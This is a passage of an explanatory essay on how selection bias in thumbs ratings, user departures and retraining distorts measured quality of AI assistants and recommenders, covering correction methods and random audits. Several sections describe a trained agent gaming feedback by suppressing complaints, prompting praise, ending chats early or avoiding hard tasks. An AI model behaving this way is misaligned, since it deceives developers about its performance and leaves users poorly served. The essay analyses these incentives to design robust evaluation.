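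So the people who left had probably run into more failures, though the study can't show that the failures made them leave. Today's assistants handle odd phrasing far better than a voice assistant from 2021, so this gap may have shrunk. A similar gap could still exist for people with unusual tasks.

### How 60% satisfaction becomes 68%

Xiu and colleagues also derive how far departures can distort a survey of active users. Suppose *N* people used the assistant last month and a share *s* of them were satisfied. Satisfied users return this month with probability *p*, and dissatisfied users with the lower probability *p* − *Δ*. Another *N*′ people come back after a break, and a share *s* of them are satisfied too. This month's active users then include

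*s*(*pN* + *N*′) satisfied people, out of *pN* + *N*′ − (1 − *s*)*ΔN* in total.

If the people coming back roughly replace those who leave, *pN* + *N*′ is close to *N*. Dividing the satisfied users by the total gives a measured satisfaction of *s* / [1 − (1 − *s*)*Δ*], which exceeds the true share by

*s*(1 − *s*)*Δ* / [1 − (1 − *s*)*Δ*].

This is the covariance formula for nonresponse again, with returning in place of responding. In the paper's example, *s* is 60% and *Δ* is 0.3, so the error is 0.072/0.88, or about 8 points, and the survey result is 68%. If there are 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied users at first, and 90% of the satisfied and 60% of the dissatisfied return, 540 and 240 remain. Another 100 people come back from a break, 60 of them satisfied, so the survey reaches 880 users, of whom 600 are satisfied.

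The assumed gap of 0.3 is more than nine times the largest effect Apple measured, which was 0.032. With a gap of 0.032, the survey would report 60.8%, which is very little bias.

The error could build up, though, if the same people were dissatisfied month after month. Suppose 90% of satisfied users and 86.8% of dissatisfied users return each month, and nobody new arrives. After a year, measured satisfaction would rise from 60% to 70%. Apple's study doesn't show whether such a build-up happens, because it measured the effect of one reply, which faded within about a week.

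### Leaving and adapting

The new users' perplexity may have fallen because people with unusual requests either left or learned to make more ordinary ones. Either change would make an assistant look better even if it hadn't improved.

Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of common requests and 50% of unusual ones, and receives 600 common and 400 unusual requests a day. Its overall success rate is 77%. If half of the unusual requests disappear because the people who made them have left, the success rate rises to 84%. If those people stay but replace these requests with common ones, it rises to 86%.

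The number of active users falls when people leave, but if they stay and change what they ask for, the number of users and the number of requests can both remain the same. Audit ratings wouldn't reveal this change either, because they would accurately measure the assistant's 86% success rate on what people now ask.

Adaptation is harmless when people learn to ask for a phone call in two words instead of nine, but it is a loss when someone who wanted to know the UV index gives up asking. Xiu and colleagues therefore advise developers to include new users' exploratory requests in their test data, because these requests show what people wanted before they learned what the assistant could do.

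### Training on the people who stay

If a developer retrains a model on current users' data, the model gets better at serving them and may get worse for everyone else, who then have more reason to leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyse this loop. In each round, the developer fits a model that minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over the current users. The size of each group in the next round is then

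current size × share who stay + newcomers,

where the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

One of their examples fits a single number, which could be the length of an assistant's answers, to two groups of users. Half of the users want short answers (−1) and half want long ones (+1). A group's loss is the squared distance between the length it wants and the length it gets, and a share e^(−loss) of the group stays. The best compromise is 0, which gives each group a loss of 1. Each group then keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its members, and newcomers replace the rest.

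This balance is unstable. Suppose the group that wants long answers is by chance 1% larger than usual and the other group 1% smaller. The best compromise moves to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.98 and raises its retention by about 2%. Because the group was already 1% larger, it now keeps about 3% more people than usual. The people who stay make up 37% of the group in the next round, so its lead grows from 1% to about 1.1%. The lead keeps growing until the model gives one group exactly the length it wants.

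Hashimoto and colleagues prove when this kind of instability occurs. People's decision to stay has to depend strongly enough on how well the model serves them, and serving one group better has to make the other sufficiently worse off. An assistant that recognises both groups and gives each the length it wants therefore avoids the problem.

They also ran a simulation in which a simple classifier could have served two equally large groups well. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds of retraining. Random fluctuations in the data were enough to start the decline.

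Their evidence from people is less direct. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. Some workers got tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English. Afterwards, they said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. Nobody actually left, and the researchers assigned the dialects, so workers may not have been typing in their own.

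The proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, ignores examples on which the model's loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those with the largest losses. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. When the method was used in the autocomplete test, the share of workers who would stay rose from 70% to 85% among those typing African-American English and fell slightly among the others. But the method gives extra weight to any data that the model predicts badly, including careless or malicious data. It also can't protect a group that has almost disappeared from the data.

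### Tests that end too early

A developer might hope to catch such problems by testing each new version on some of its users before releasing it. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, proves that in a simple model of a recommender system, a short test can point the wrong way. New users arrive in every period, and existing users leave with probability

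(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

Here *q* is the quality of the recommendations, such as the share that users click, and *e* is a user's tendency to stay, which the system can't observe.

In Ma's simulation, the old algorithm has a quality of 75% for one segment of users and 25% for another. A new algorithm raises the poorly served segment to about 44% and lowers the well-served one to about 70%. Ma's formulas give these results:

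| | Old algorithm | New algorithm during a one-period test | New algorithm in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

During the test, recommendations improve and fewer users leave, but the system eventually has 3.5% fewer users than before and serves them worse on average. Poorly served users don't stay long, so their segment soon reaches its new size. Well-served users stay for many periods, so a small rise in their departures takes a long time to have its full effect, but there are more of them to lose. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

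In this model, average quality and the number of users always rise or fall together in the long run, so the test misleads only because it ends too soon. Ma presents no field data and leaves for future work how the changing mix of users affects the data that developers use to train new models.

### Paying an assistant to keep its users

An average over active users doesn't penalize a system for losing users. A developer could instead reward the system for everything a user does before leaving. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen et al., 2022) studies a program that recommends one article after another and aims to get as many clicks as possible from each user. Whenever a user doesn't click, they may leave for good. Trying out an article they might not want therefore risks losing the user, along with whatever the program would have learned from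 them.

In one worked example, a system recommends two kinds of article, here called economics and sport, and every user leaves at the first article they don't click. One group, 40% of users, clicks on economics 50% of the time and on sport 40%. The other 60% of users click on economics 28% of the time and on sport 39%. Sport is the better opening choice, with a 39.4% chance of a click against 36.8% for economics. But each click on sport makes it slightly more likely that the user belongs to the group that prefers economics. After six clicks on sport in a row, that group makes up about 44% of the remaining users, and the best policy switches to economics.

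The switch gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user over always recommending sport, but it shows that even an ideal policy can end up serving a different audience from the one that arrived. Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that, with two types of user and two kinds of article, a program can learn nearly the best policy without knowing the click rates in advance. The total clicks it loses while learning grow roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the loss per user shrinks as more users arrive.

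If the program is rewarded for total clicks, it has no reason to drive anyone away, because a user who never clicks doesn't lower the total. If it were rewarded for total thumbs ratings instead, with a thumbs-down counting as −1, it would gain from losing a user who leaves mostly thumbs-down. For every departure to reduce the reward, the developer would have to reward the program for keeping users. Some recommender systems already do this. Ma cites one for a short-video platform, trained with a reward for shortening the time until users return.

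But people can keep coming back for bad reasons. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a recommender learned to make its users' political views more extreme. The simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing views, so the result shows what a recommender can learn when people react this way, not how often they do.

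An assistant could benefit from a reward for return visits without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose someone asks how to fill in a tax form. After a complete answer, they might not return until next year, while an answer that covers one page at a time brings them back three times this week. The reward favours the worse answer. Similarly, a lonely user may return less often after an assistant helps them make friends.

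Whether retention is a good reward depends on what people use the assistant for. In Apple's study, helpful replies brought people back sooner, probably because many of the requests were for everyday needs, such as the weather. When a good answer solves a problem permanently, a helpful reply could instead delay the user's return. Retention is also a weak training signal, since even with 14,000 users, Apple could detect the effect of an unhelpful reply for only two or three days.

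A developer could instead track departures without training on them, and investigate when one group of users starts to leave faster than the rest. The developer would have to ask some of those users why they left, because it can't tell from the number of departures alone whether they gave up or got what they came for.

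## Correcting the data afterwards

A developer who already has a skewed set of ratings can try to correct it with one of several statistical methods. Engineers have used some of these in recommender systems for years. Each method relies on an assumption about why ratings are missing, and the correction fails if that assumption is wrong.

### Two counts and three unknowns

In the 1,000 conversations that brought 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, let *s* be the share of satisfied users, and let satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates *p*₊ and *p*₋. The developer then knows that

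*s* *p*₊ = 0.008 and (1 − *s*) *p*₋ = 0.010.

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, which is why these counts fit a quality of 80% as well as one of 44%. If dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the solution is

*s* = 8κ / (8κ + 10).

| κ | Share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

The ratings contain no information about κ, so the developer has to get it from another source or assume a value. *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the same point about recommender systems. When a missing rating is informative, it may be impossible for any method to estimate the quantity of interest, and it is then doubtful whether anyone can rank the methods on real data.

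### Weighting and grouping

Inverse-propensity weighting is the method used earlier for an assistant that asks random users for ratings, in which each rating with propensity *p* counts 1/*p* times. With *N* conversations, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*, summed over the rated conversations.

A common variant, called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights Σ 1/*pᵢ* instead of *N*. Its estimates usually vary less but have a small bias. Both versions require the true propensities, and none can be zero. When users volunteer feedback, the developer has to estimate the propensities.

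Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommender systems and worked out what a wrong estimate costs. If the developer uses *p̂* where the true propensity is *p*, the first formula is off by

mean[*y* × (*p*/*p̂* − 1)].

A satisfied user who is twice as likely to respond as the developer thinks therefore counts double.

To test the method with known propensities, Schnabel and colleagues used a model to fill in the missing ratings in a public set of film ratings. They then revealed 5% of the completed set, with high ratings much more likely to be revealed than low ones, and compared two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The revealed ratings alone gave estimates of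 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look far better, because so few one-star ratings were revealed. Weighting the revealed ratings corrected the estimates to 0.102 and 0.026.

Post-stratification sorts conversations into groups, takes the average rating in each, and combines the averages according to the groups' true sizes:

estimate = Σ π_c *m*_c,

where π_c is group *c*'s share of all conversations and *m*_c its average recorded rating. This is how a developer who could identify new accounts corrected 85% to 80% in the earlier example. It works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a group are equally likely to respond.

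In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a form of post-stratification on simulated feedback, with conversations grouped by topic. When response rates differed only between topics, the correction cut the error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.8. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the plain average was 36 points too low, and the corrected average was still too low by 26 points.

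### Lessons from song ratings

Recommender systems had this problem long before chatbots did, and clear evidence comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the songs it played from one to five stars. In 2006, researchers asked them to rate ten more songs, picked at random from a list of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) compared these ratings with the ones 5,400 listeners had chosen to give. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. About 65% of the listeners also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

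The researchers used the random ratings to estimate how likely listeners were to volunteer a rating for a song, depending on how many stars they would give it. For five-star songs, for example, they divided the share of all listener–song pairs that had a volunteered five-star rating by the share of random songs that got five stars. Using data from 400 listeners, they estimated response rates of 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5% for one- to five-star songs. When they added these rates to a model that predicted other listeners' ratings, its average error on random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71.

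Marlin and colleagues then had the model learn the response rates from the volunteered ratings. They used the good estimates as a prior, but even with a strong prior, the predictions were much worse than with the rates held fixed. Because the model had too many unknowns to estimate, it fit the data by treating almost every missing rating as a two.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the response rates, which researchers later had to correct for, partly to the product's design. Rating a song was the only way to influence what the station played, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest. In the survey, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and 37% songs they felt neutral about. The ratings also steered the station towards music its listeners liked, so they presumably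 heard few songs they hated.

Response rates can also depend on the song. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, let the chance of a rating be

1 / (1 + e^(−(σ_v + ω_d))),

where σ_v depends on how many stars the listener would give and ω_d on which song it is, since a station may promote some songs more than others. On random songs, this model and the simpler one both predicted ratings better than methods that ignored why ratings were missing.

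Schnabel and colleagues later applied weighting to the LaunchCast data. They used 5% of the random ratings to help estimate the propensities, and the mean squared error of their predictions fell from 1.89 to 0.99. For a second dataset, 290 online workers shopped for a coat and rated some they had looked at and some picked at random. This time the researchers estimated propensities only from recorded traits of the shoppers and coats, and the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in many ways, but one would expect a smaller gain when the estimated propensities can't depend on the missing opinion itself.

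In both datasets, the researchers could see these gains only because they tested on randomly chosen items. Marlin and colleagues imagine a service where people rate only the items they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on held-back ratings from the same service, even though the unrated items might all deserve one star.

### Predicting the missing ratings

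A developer could also predict every missing rating, perhaps with another model as the judge. Doubly robust estimation combines such predictions with weighting. It starts from the prediction *ŷ* for every conversation, and uses the rated ones to estimate how far the predictions are off:

mean of *ŷᵢ* + (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)/*p̂ᵢ*, with the sum over rated conversations.

The name means that the result is correct if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. The earlier example of new and experienced users, where the raw ratings gave 85% instead of 80%, shows how.

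| Predicted satisfaction (new, experienced) | Assumed response rates (new, experienced) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 90% (right) | 2%, 2% (wrong) | 80% |
| 50%, 50% (wrong) | 1%, 3% (right) | 80% |
| 50%, 50% (wrong) | 2%, 2% (wrong) | 85% |

When silence is informative, good predictions no longer protect the estimate. Suppose the judge predicts an 80% chance of satisfaction for each of the 1,000 conversations in the earlier example, which is exactly right on average. The developer assumes that every user has a 1.8% chance of leaving a rating. The 8 thumbs-up exceed the prediction by 0.2 each and the 10 thumbs-down fall short by 0.8 each, for a total of −6.4. Dividing by 0.018 and then by 1,000 gives −0.356, so the method changes the correct 80% to 44%. The predictions were too high only for the users who leave ratings, but the method can't distinguish this from predictions that are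 too high for everyone.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the same idea to train language models. They have a large set of comparisons judged by an AI model and a small set judged by people. The training loss is

loss on the AI's labels − weighted mean of (loss on the AI's labels − loss on people's labels),

where the second term uses only the comparisons that people judged. In tests on writing with a given sentiment, summarising and short dialogues, the method came close to training on human labels alone. But it takes the human labels as accurate. If they came from volunteers, the second term would measure how the AI judge differs from volunteers, and training would inherit the volunteers' bias.

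### Something that changes only the response rate

The economist James Heckman proposed a different solution in 1979. His selection model treats the decision to respond as a second outcome, driven partly by a willingness that nobody observes. If this willingness and the ratings follow a joint normal distribution, and a share *p* of people respond, the recorded average is

μ + *c* × λ(*p*), where λ(*p*) = φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*))/*p*.

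Here μ is the true average, and *c* is negative if unhappy people are more likely to respond. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The factor λ is large when few people respond and shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1.

The developer can't work out both μ and *c* from one recorded average, so they need something that changes the response rate but not the ratings users would give. Suppose users score an assistant out of ten. A random half see a small feedback button, and 2% of them respond, with an average score of 4.58. The other half see a large button, and 20% respond, with an average of 5.60. λ is 2.42 at the 2% response rate and 1.40 at the 20% rate. The average is 1.02 higher with the large button and λ is 1.02 lower, so *c* is −1 and μ is 5.60 + 1.40 = 7.0.

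The method is sensitive to its assumption. If the large button annoys people and lowers their scores by half a point, the second average is 5.10. The same calculation then gives a true average of about 5.8 instead of 7.0, an error more than twice as large as the half-point drop that caused it.

Natural variation in the assistant's behaviour can replace a randomly assigned button only if it affects whether people respond without changing what they think of the answer. A warmer tone, for example, raises the response rate but is unsuitable because it probably also changes people's opinion of the answer. Without a suitable source of variation, the model can still produce an estimate from the exact shape of the λ curve, but that estimate depends on the normal distribution being exactly right.

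Even a good shifter isn't enough without a further assumption. If a developer collects thumbs ratings with two button sizes, the data consist of four counts, thumbs up and thumbs down for each size. But there are five unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users for each size. Assuming a normal distribution supplies the missing constraint by specifying how the response rates change together.

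### Settling for a range

A developer who distrusts all these assumptions can calculate how good or bad the truth could be. The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds. If a share *f* of users respond with an average *m*, and ratings run from 0 to 1, the true average lies between

*f* *m* and *f* *m* + (1 − *f*).

The bounds assume only that the recorded ratings are what those users really think. They give a range of 0.8% to 99% for the ordinary assistant. The apologetic one received 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so its range is 0.8% to 99.6%. Both ranges contain the true 80%, but they don't help the developer choose between the versions.

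If the developer makes the mild assumption that dissatisfied users are between one and five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the formula for κ narrows the range to 44% to 80%. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a way to train a recommender on this principle. The developer sets a limit on how far the true propensities might be from the estimated ones, then trains the recommender to do well under the worst propensities within that limit.

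For comparing two versions, there is a sharper tool. David Lee, another economist, published it in 2009 to evaluate a job-training programme, where researchers could see wages only for people who had found work. It requires random assignment, and it assumes that the new version moves everyone's willingness to respond in the same direction, if at all. If apologies only ever keep people quiet, everyone who rated the apologetic assistant would have rated the ordinary one too. The ordinary assistant's extra raters make up a share

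(1.8% − 1.2%) / 1.8% = 1/3

of its 18 ratings, or 6. The developer doesn't know which 6, so removes the worst and then the best. Without 6 thumbs-down, approval of the ordinary assistant is 8 in 12, or 67%. Without 6 thumbs-up, it is 2 in 12, or 17%. Approval of the apologetic assistant is 67%, so apologies improved it by somewhere between 0 and 50 points. The range includes the true effect, which is zero, whereas the raw ratings show a gain of 22 points. It covers only people who would rate either version, and with so few ratings the developer would also have to allow for chance.

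The assumption about direction is risky for a trained agent. When a developer drops unrated conversations, training rewards the agent both for silencing complaints and for attracting praise. Suppose it does both, and the new version receives 14 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down from the same 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users. The total is still 18, so Lee's method removes nothing and gives a single estimate rather than a range. Approval appears to have risen from 44% to 78%, although users are no more satisfied than before.

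### Two recent methods for assistants

Two methods from 2026 deal with feedback on language models specifically, though their authors have tested both only on simulated feedback.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, a method for signals such as copying, where the log records either approval or nothing. It sorts interactions into four hidden groups by whether the user liked the response and whether the user tends to act on opinions. A copied response must be in the group where the user liked it and acted, but an uncopied one could be in any of the other three.

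ImplicitRM trains two networks. One estimates *a*, the chance that a user likes a response, and the other *t*, the chance that the user acts. If the response was not copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

*g* = *a*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *at*).

For a factual answer with an *a* of 80% and a *t* of 90%, *g* is 29%, so a missing copy is bad news. For casual conversation with the same *a* and a *t* of 1%, *g* is 79.8%, and silence means almost nothing. The first network, which becomes the reward model, then learns by minimising

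−mean[*g* log *a* + (1 − *g*) log(1 − *a*)],

with *g* set to 1 for copied responses. The second network has a matching objective.

A theorem in the paper states that if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones, this objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one the developer would use if every preference were visible. That is a strong assumption, because the log of copies reveals only the product *at*. If 80% of users like a response and 1% of those copy it, the log looks the same as if 40% like it and 2% of those copy it. The two networks are also interchangeable in the formula for that product, so they would fit the log equally well if they were swapped.

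The experiments used three public datasets in which every response already had a score. The researchers split the scores into liked and disliked at the median. Their simulated users acted on every liked response and on half of the disliked ones, but their actions on disliked responses left no record. The researchers then hid or revealed liked responses at random to set the recording rate. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

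| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, though another method had a lower average absolute error on the first two. Basic weighting and doubly robust estimation sometimes did worse than no correction. The researchers had to adapt these two methods by treating silence as dislike, the error ImplicitRM is meant to avoid.

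The researchers also used the reward models to train two small language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one model's safety score rose to 93% with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% when silence counted as dislike. The AI judge scored only safety, so refusing too much would not have lowered a model's score.

These results are good, but the simulated problem was easier than the one the paper describes. In the simulation, according to the paper, every liked response was equally likely to have a copy recorded, whereas real users copy factual answers far more than conversation. The tests also used recording rates of at least 10% of liked responses, and real products often have much lower rates.

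Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco estimate an assistant's overall quality from its thumbs ratings. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped almost half of the answers because their prompts fitted none of them. They assigned each topic a response rate for satisfied users, between 2% and 12%, and a factor by which dissatisfied users were more likely to respond. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%.

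Their best model is Bayesian, meaning it combines the data with a prior, which is what the developer believes before seeing the data. The prior assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide uncertainty in both figures. It doesn't favour any particular level of quality. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

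| Dissatisfied users likelier to respond by a factor of up to | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Post-stratification by topic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Bayesian model with a vague prior | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Bayesian model with the informed prior | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

Across all settings, the informed model missed the truth by 4 to 13 points and the plain average by 2.5 to 43. (The paper's abstract gives the lower figure for the plain average as 25, but its results don't support that.) At a factor of up to 10, the four Bayesian models without prior knowledge of response rates missed by 22 to 33 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the informed model did worse than the plain average because its prior led it to correct for a bias that wasn't there.

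The informed model also gave a realistic measure of its uncertainty. In 50 repetitions with a factor of up to 10, its 95% intervals always contained the true quality, but they were typically 40 points wide. Post-stratification gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none contained the true quality.

Much of this success comes from a prior that suited the simulation. Satisfied users in the simulation responded 7% of the time on average, exactly the centre of the prior. Applied to the 1,000 conversations, a κ of 2.5 gives a quality of 67%, while values across the prior's most plausible range, 1.4 to 4.6, give qualities from 53% to 79%. A developer whose users differ from the prior would get a different answer from the same ratings and would have no way to notice. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a check against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged, which seems essential.

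### When the agent changes the response rates

All these methods measure or assume response rates only once. Morandi and Viswanathan write that their priors carry over to new versions of a model as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. But a trained agent can change response rates even when the buttons stay the same. Meta's chatbot, for example, got more hearts with the same heart button, perhaps partly by saying goodbye early.

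The earlier weights of 100 per thumbs-up and 20 per thumbs-down, which overrated the apologetic assistant, also fail when an agent makes satisfied users more likely to rate it. Suppose training produces a version that 2% of satisfied users rate, twice the earlier share. It receives 16 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, which the weights turn into 1,600 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users. The self-normalised estimate of satisfaction is then 1,600 out of 1,800, or 89%, while the true rate is still 80%.

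In this case the developer can tell that something has changed, because the weights add up to 1,800 users when there were only 1,000 conversations. But an agent can also shift both response rates without changing the total. If satisfied users respond at 1.125% and dissatisfied ones at 2.5%, the developer receives 9 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. The weights then add up to exactly 1,000, and the estimated quality is 90%. A version that actually satisfied 900 users, with the old response rates, would have produced the same feedback.

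Fixed weights also affect what training rewards. Without weights, and with silence dropped and a baseline of 0, the agent gains 8 points by doubling the thumbs-up from 8 to 16, and 10 points by silencing all 10 complaints. With weights, it gains 800 from the extra thumbs-up and only 200 from the missing complaints. The weights therefore shift the agent's incentive away from suppressing complaints and strongly towards prompting praise. If the weights always matched the current response rates, the agent would gain nothing from either, because the weights would cancel any change in the rates.

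A developer can use its own records to correct for changes in which answers its model gives. It can calculate how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give a particular answer and reweight old ratings accordingly, as Xia and colleagues do for answers written by different models. But the developer has no comparable record for a user's decision to respond.

### Why rare ratings defeat weighting

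Weights become unusable as propensities approach zero. Suppose training makes the assistant so soothing that each of its 200 dissatisfied users has only a 0.1% chance of complaining, while satisfied users respond at 1% as before. Even if the developer knows these rates exactly, there is an 82% chance that no complaint arrives among 1,000 conversations, and the estimated satisfaction rate is then 100%. If one complaint arrives, it gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate drops to about 44%. Both estimates are far from the true rate of 80%.

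More data helps, but slowly. Schnabel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the likely error that is proportional to 1/(*p*√*N*) when all *N* possible ratings have the same propensity *p*. If the propensity halves, the developer needs four times as many possible ratings to keep the same bound.

Engineers often cap the weights instead. Schnabel and colleagues note that overestimating small propensities can help if it steadies the result more than it biases it. With a maximum weight of 100, the estimate in the example would usually be either 100% or 89%. The estimate varies less, but it is now too high most of the time.

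An incentive to avoid bad ratings makes this worse over time, because training makes bad ratings increasingly rare, and the correction depends most on those ratings.

### What refitting can repair

The obvious response is to measure the response rates again for each version. The LaunchCast method works here too, provided that the developer has audit ratings from a random sample of the new version's users. If the audit finds that 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 conversations brought 16 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, the new rates are

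*p*₊ = 0.016/0.8 = 2% and *p*₋ = 0.010/0.2 = 5%.

With these rates, the weights give 80% again, but only because the developer took that figure from the audit. Refitting therefore adds nothing to the audit's estimate of the overall average.

A developer can learn little about any one of 100 topics from an audit of 400 users, but might learn a lot from a year's thumbs ratings. If response rates are similar across topics, the developer can estimate them from the audit and apply them to the larger set, much as researchers used 400 LaunchCast listeners to estimate the rates for thousands of others. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes several recommender methods of this type, which use a few unbiased ratings to adjust propensities and predictions learned from many biased ones. But if the assistant suppresses complaints mainly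 about legal questions, using an average response rate will hide the problem in that topic.

Refitting on ordinary ratings alone doesn't work, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about κ. New weights can't recover complaints that nobody made. The weights also arrive late, because the developer can measure a version's response rates only after people have used it, and by then training may have changed those rates. Cursor releases a new Composer about every five hours, so auditing 400 users for each version would take about 1,900 audit ratings a day.

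## Collecting feedback so that the agent cannot choose it

Corrections made after feedback is collected depend on response rates that the agent may already have changed. A developer can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which interactions will count, whom to ask for a rating and when to ask. Statisticians and engineers have developed several ways to do this, but most of the evidence for them comes from surveys and simulations rather than AI assistants.

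### Counting every episode

In a medical trial, patients who feel worse may stop taking the new drug. If researchers compared only the patients who finished the course, the drug could look better than it is. Researchers therefore usually use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped.

A developer can score an agent in the same way, by dividing its successes by the number of tasks it received. The agent that learned to avoid hard tasks and then medium ones raised its average recorded rating every round, but it completed 63%, then 53%, then 30% of the 300 tasks it received each round. Cursor applied the same principle when it began to count Composer's broken tool calls as failures.

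The agent also must not be able to change the number its feedback is divided by. For example, if users can react to messages with hearts, a chatbot can raise its hearts per message by ending conversations early, without earning more hearts. This wouldn't raise its hearts per assigned user.

To include every user in the count, a developer needs a result for each one. A program can check whether code runs, but not what a silent user thought. In the earlier comparison, versions A and B each started with 1,000 users and lost 100. Of the 900 who stayed, 800 were satisfied with A and 700 with B. If the developer counts all 1,000 and knows nothing about those who left, satisfaction is between 80% and 90% for A and between 70% and 80% for B. A's apparent lead of 11 points could then be anything from 0 to 20. To narrow the range, someone has to find the people who left and ask them whether they were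 satisfied.

### Drawing audits at random

Asking everyone is expensive, but a random sample is enough. Suppose a program that the agent can't influence picks each of *N* conversations for an audit with probability *q*. It does so only after the conversation has ended, so the agent can't behave differently when it is being audited. Let *δᵢ* be 1 if the program picks conversation *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *yᵢ* be the rating its user would give. If everyone picked replies, the estimate of average satisfaction is

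(1/*N*) × Σ *δᵢ* *yᵢ*/*q*.

Since *δᵢ* is 1 a fraction *q* of the time, each term averages *yᵢ*, and the estimate is unbiased whatever the agent does.

The cost is random error. The ratio *δᵢ*/*q* equals 1/*q* with probability *q* and is otherwise 0. Its square therefore averages 1/*q*, and its variance is 1/*q* − 1. Because the draws are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the estimate is

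(1/*q* − 1) × mean(*y*²)/*N*.

*On Variances of Estimators of a Total Population Under Several Procedures* (1976) derives the same factor for a total and credits the proof to the statistician William Hurwitz. With 1,000 conversations and 80% satisfaction, the typical error is 8.5 percentage points at an audit rate of 10% and 28 points at a rate of 1%.

Much of this error arises because the number of audited conversations varies by chance. If the developer divides the number of satisfied users by the number actually audited, instead of by *qN*, the typical error at a 10% rate falls to about 3.8 points. In a large product, the error then depends almost entirely on how many conversations the developer audits. About 400 audits give a typical error of 2 points, whether there were 100,000 conversations or 100 million. With 400 audits for each of two versions, a difference of less than about 5.5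 points could easily be due to chance.

Random audits also make it safe to drop unrated conversations from training. When users volunteer ratings, training only on rated conversations pushes up *p*(*a*) × (*m*(*a*) − *b*), so the agent can gain by changing who responds. In an audit, *p*(*a*) is *q* for every action, so training pushes up *q* × (*m*(*a*) − *b*), which only better ratings can raise. A few hundred ratings would give very noisy updates, though, so a developer would more likely use them to choose between versions or correct a reward model.

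### Following up the silent users

A developer who already has volunteered ratings can concentrate on the users who gave none. Hurwitz and Morris Hansen proposed this for postal surveys in 1946. The researchers post a questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then interview a random sample of the people who didn't return it. If *n*₁ people respond with an average of *ȳ*₁, *n*₀ don't respond, and the follow-up finds an average of *ȳ*₀₁, the combined estimate is

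(*n*₁ *ȳ*₁ + *n*₀ *ȳ*₀₁) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

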